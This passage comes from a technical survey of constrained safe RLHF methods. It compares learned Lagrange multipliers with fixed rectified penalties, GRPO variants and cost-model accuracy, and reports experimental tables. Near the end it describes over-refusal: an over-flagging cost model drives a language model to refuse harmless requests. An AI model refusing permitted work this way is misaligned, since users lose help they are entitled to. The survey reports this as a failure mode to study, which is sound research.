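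They tested this on a model whose average cost was already under the limit while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, reduced the number of unsafe responses by replacing each cost C with max(0, C), so that safe responses no longer offset unsafe ones. RePO keeps a multiplier, but because rectified costs are never negative, ordinary dual ascent could only raise the multiplier, as in robot tasks with a limit of zero.

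*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises a different objection, that Safe RLHF gives no guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit. The paper replaces that limit with one that must hold with high probability.

### Newer versions of the learned multiplier

Several later methods keep the multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same logarithmic update for models that also take images as input. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned multiplier with one PPO update per round, though its language experiment used Pythia-70m, which is about a hundred times smaller than Alpaca-7B.

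Others change how λ moves. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes "optimistic" updates with a convergence guarantee for the final policy. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien had already linked optimistic updates of λ to the augmented Lagrangian. The 2026 paper also points out that with a KL penalty, the best policy for a fixed λ has a closed form. For one reward and one cost, it is proportional to

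π_ref · exp((R − λC)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model. This policy is unique, so the ties that arise on a straight return-cost frontier cannot occur. In theory, then, language models avoid one of the difficulties of robot tasks. A small rise in λ lowers the average cost by that rise times the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, divided by β. A weaker KL penalty therefore makes the cost more sensitive to λ.

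*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the multiplier to GRPO, an algorithm that needs no critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The designer can combine the reward and the cost before standardising, or standardise each one first. Suppose one of eight answers breaks a rule and has a cost of 1, while the others have a cost of 0. The standard deviation is then 0.33 for the costs, and suppose it is 3 for the rewards. With equal weights, combining first gives the reward about nine times the influence of the cost, while standardising each one first gives them equal influence.

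Girgis and colleagues say that combining first distorts the multipliers. But this order is arguably closer to the original Lagrangian, because dividing a whole group by a single number does not change the trade-off between reward and cost within that group. Its practical weakness is that it still depends on units.

They tested both orders on school mathematics problems. The reward was for short answers, and the constraints were correctness and two formatting rules. The table shows the share of correct answers for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

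| Parameters | PPO-Lag | GRPO, combined first | GRPO, standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60.4% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Standardising first did better than combining first at every model size. PPO-Lag did slightly better still on the largest model, but on the 3-billion-parameter one its answers were more than twice as long as GRPO's, so that baseline may have been badly tuned. In a separate driving test, a model that takes images and text was allowed to leave the drivable area in 1% of scenes. It did so in 7.2% of real test scenes when standardising first, 11.3% when combining first and 10.9% with PPO-Lag. The test scenes were harder than the training ones, which may partly explain why all three exceeded the limit.

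### A fixed penalty instead

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF, because it has to adjust the model and λ at the same time. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the learned multiplier for similar reasons. They regard it as costly to tune, and point out that its guarantees hold only for an average over policies. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

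J_R − λ·max(0, g)

with a constant λ. In the toy problem, an ordinary penalty with λ fixed at 1.2 lowers the cost well below the limit of 25. The rectified penalty disappears below the limit, so the cost settles at exactly 25, and the same is true of any λ above the right multiplier of 1. The designer only has to choose a λ that is high enough.

Pandit and colleagues prove that the violation is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of the reward. For rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, this guarantee requires a λ of at least 100. The proof implicitly assumes that rewards are never negative, and if they can be as low as −10, the guarantee requires a λ twice as large. In practice, the researchers use a moderate λ chosen by trial and error.

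That choice still matters. When λ varied between 3 and 10 during training, many responses to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) remained unsafe. With λ fixed at 30, every response was safe by the cost model's score, but many became much less helpful. λ was both larger and fixed in the second run, so the comparison does not show which change mattered.

Noise could explain why a high λ is too cautious, even though it is harmless in theory. If the code checks each batch for a violation, the average penalty is λ times the share of batches measured as over the limit. With λ = 30 and a correct multiplier of 1, training settles where only one batch in 30 is measured as over the limit, which puts the true cost well below it. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the best λ depends on the task.

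CS-RLHF also replaces Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels. To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each of the four combinations and asked people to judge the responses.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | learned multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | fixed, rectified | 70.3% | 63.0% |
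| CS-RLHF | learned multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | fixed, rectified | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18.3 points with the new one. The third row may understate what a learned multiplier can do, because the new cost model's scores lie between 0 and 1, while Safe RLHF used limits as low as −3 on an unbounded scale. If the step size was still Safe RLHF's 0.04, a violation of 0.3 would raise a λ of 1 by only about 1% per update.

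In a separate comparison on 1,172 prompts, people preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with each tie counted as half a win.

### When the cost itself is wrong

A robot simulator gives the exact cost of driving through a hazard, whereas in language model training even the "measured" cost is a cost model's prediction. Comparing the critic with test episodes therefore cannot reveal errors in how the cost model scores harm, and finding them takes human labels. Training also pushes the policy towards whatever the cost model scores as safe, so over-optimisation can affect the cost as well as the reward.

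Estimates of the cost model's error vary widely. Dai and colleagues report that their cost models classified 96% of responses correctly in round 1 and about 85% in the next two. Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 examples from that project's test data. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, an accuracy of 58%. These results are hard to reconcile unless the two groups used different model versions or thresholds. Pandit and colleagues blame the ranking part of the training loss, since five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels. A cost model that flags too many safe responses keeps λ high and makes the language model refuse harmless requests, and changing the step size for λ does not correct this.

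### Sensitivity to the multiplier's settings

Nobody appears to have measured how sensitive language-model training is to the multiplier's settings as carefully as Spoor and colleagues or Tomilin and colleagues did for simulated control. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, but they changed the learned multiplier's step size and starting value only together, between rounds that also used different data. Moskovitz and colleagues varied the targets, and Pandit and colleagues tried two settings of λ. The reports of slow multipliers under tanh suggest that implementation details matter, but they do not measure how much.

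The gap matters because Safe RLHF makes only three or four passes over its prompts in each round, which leaves few updates to correct a poor starting value of λ. Some training runs are longer. In the driving test by Girgis and colleagues, the multipliers were still changing after about 2,500 steps.

A sweep would take much less compute for methods that apply λ after training, because trying another value requires no retraining. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) computes λ once on a small calibration set and uses it to steer a frozen model's choice of words. Pandit and colleagues also tried generating ten responses per prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward after a penalty for cost above the limit. On 80 prompts, this gave 76 safe responses with CS-RLHF and 49 with Safe RLHF.
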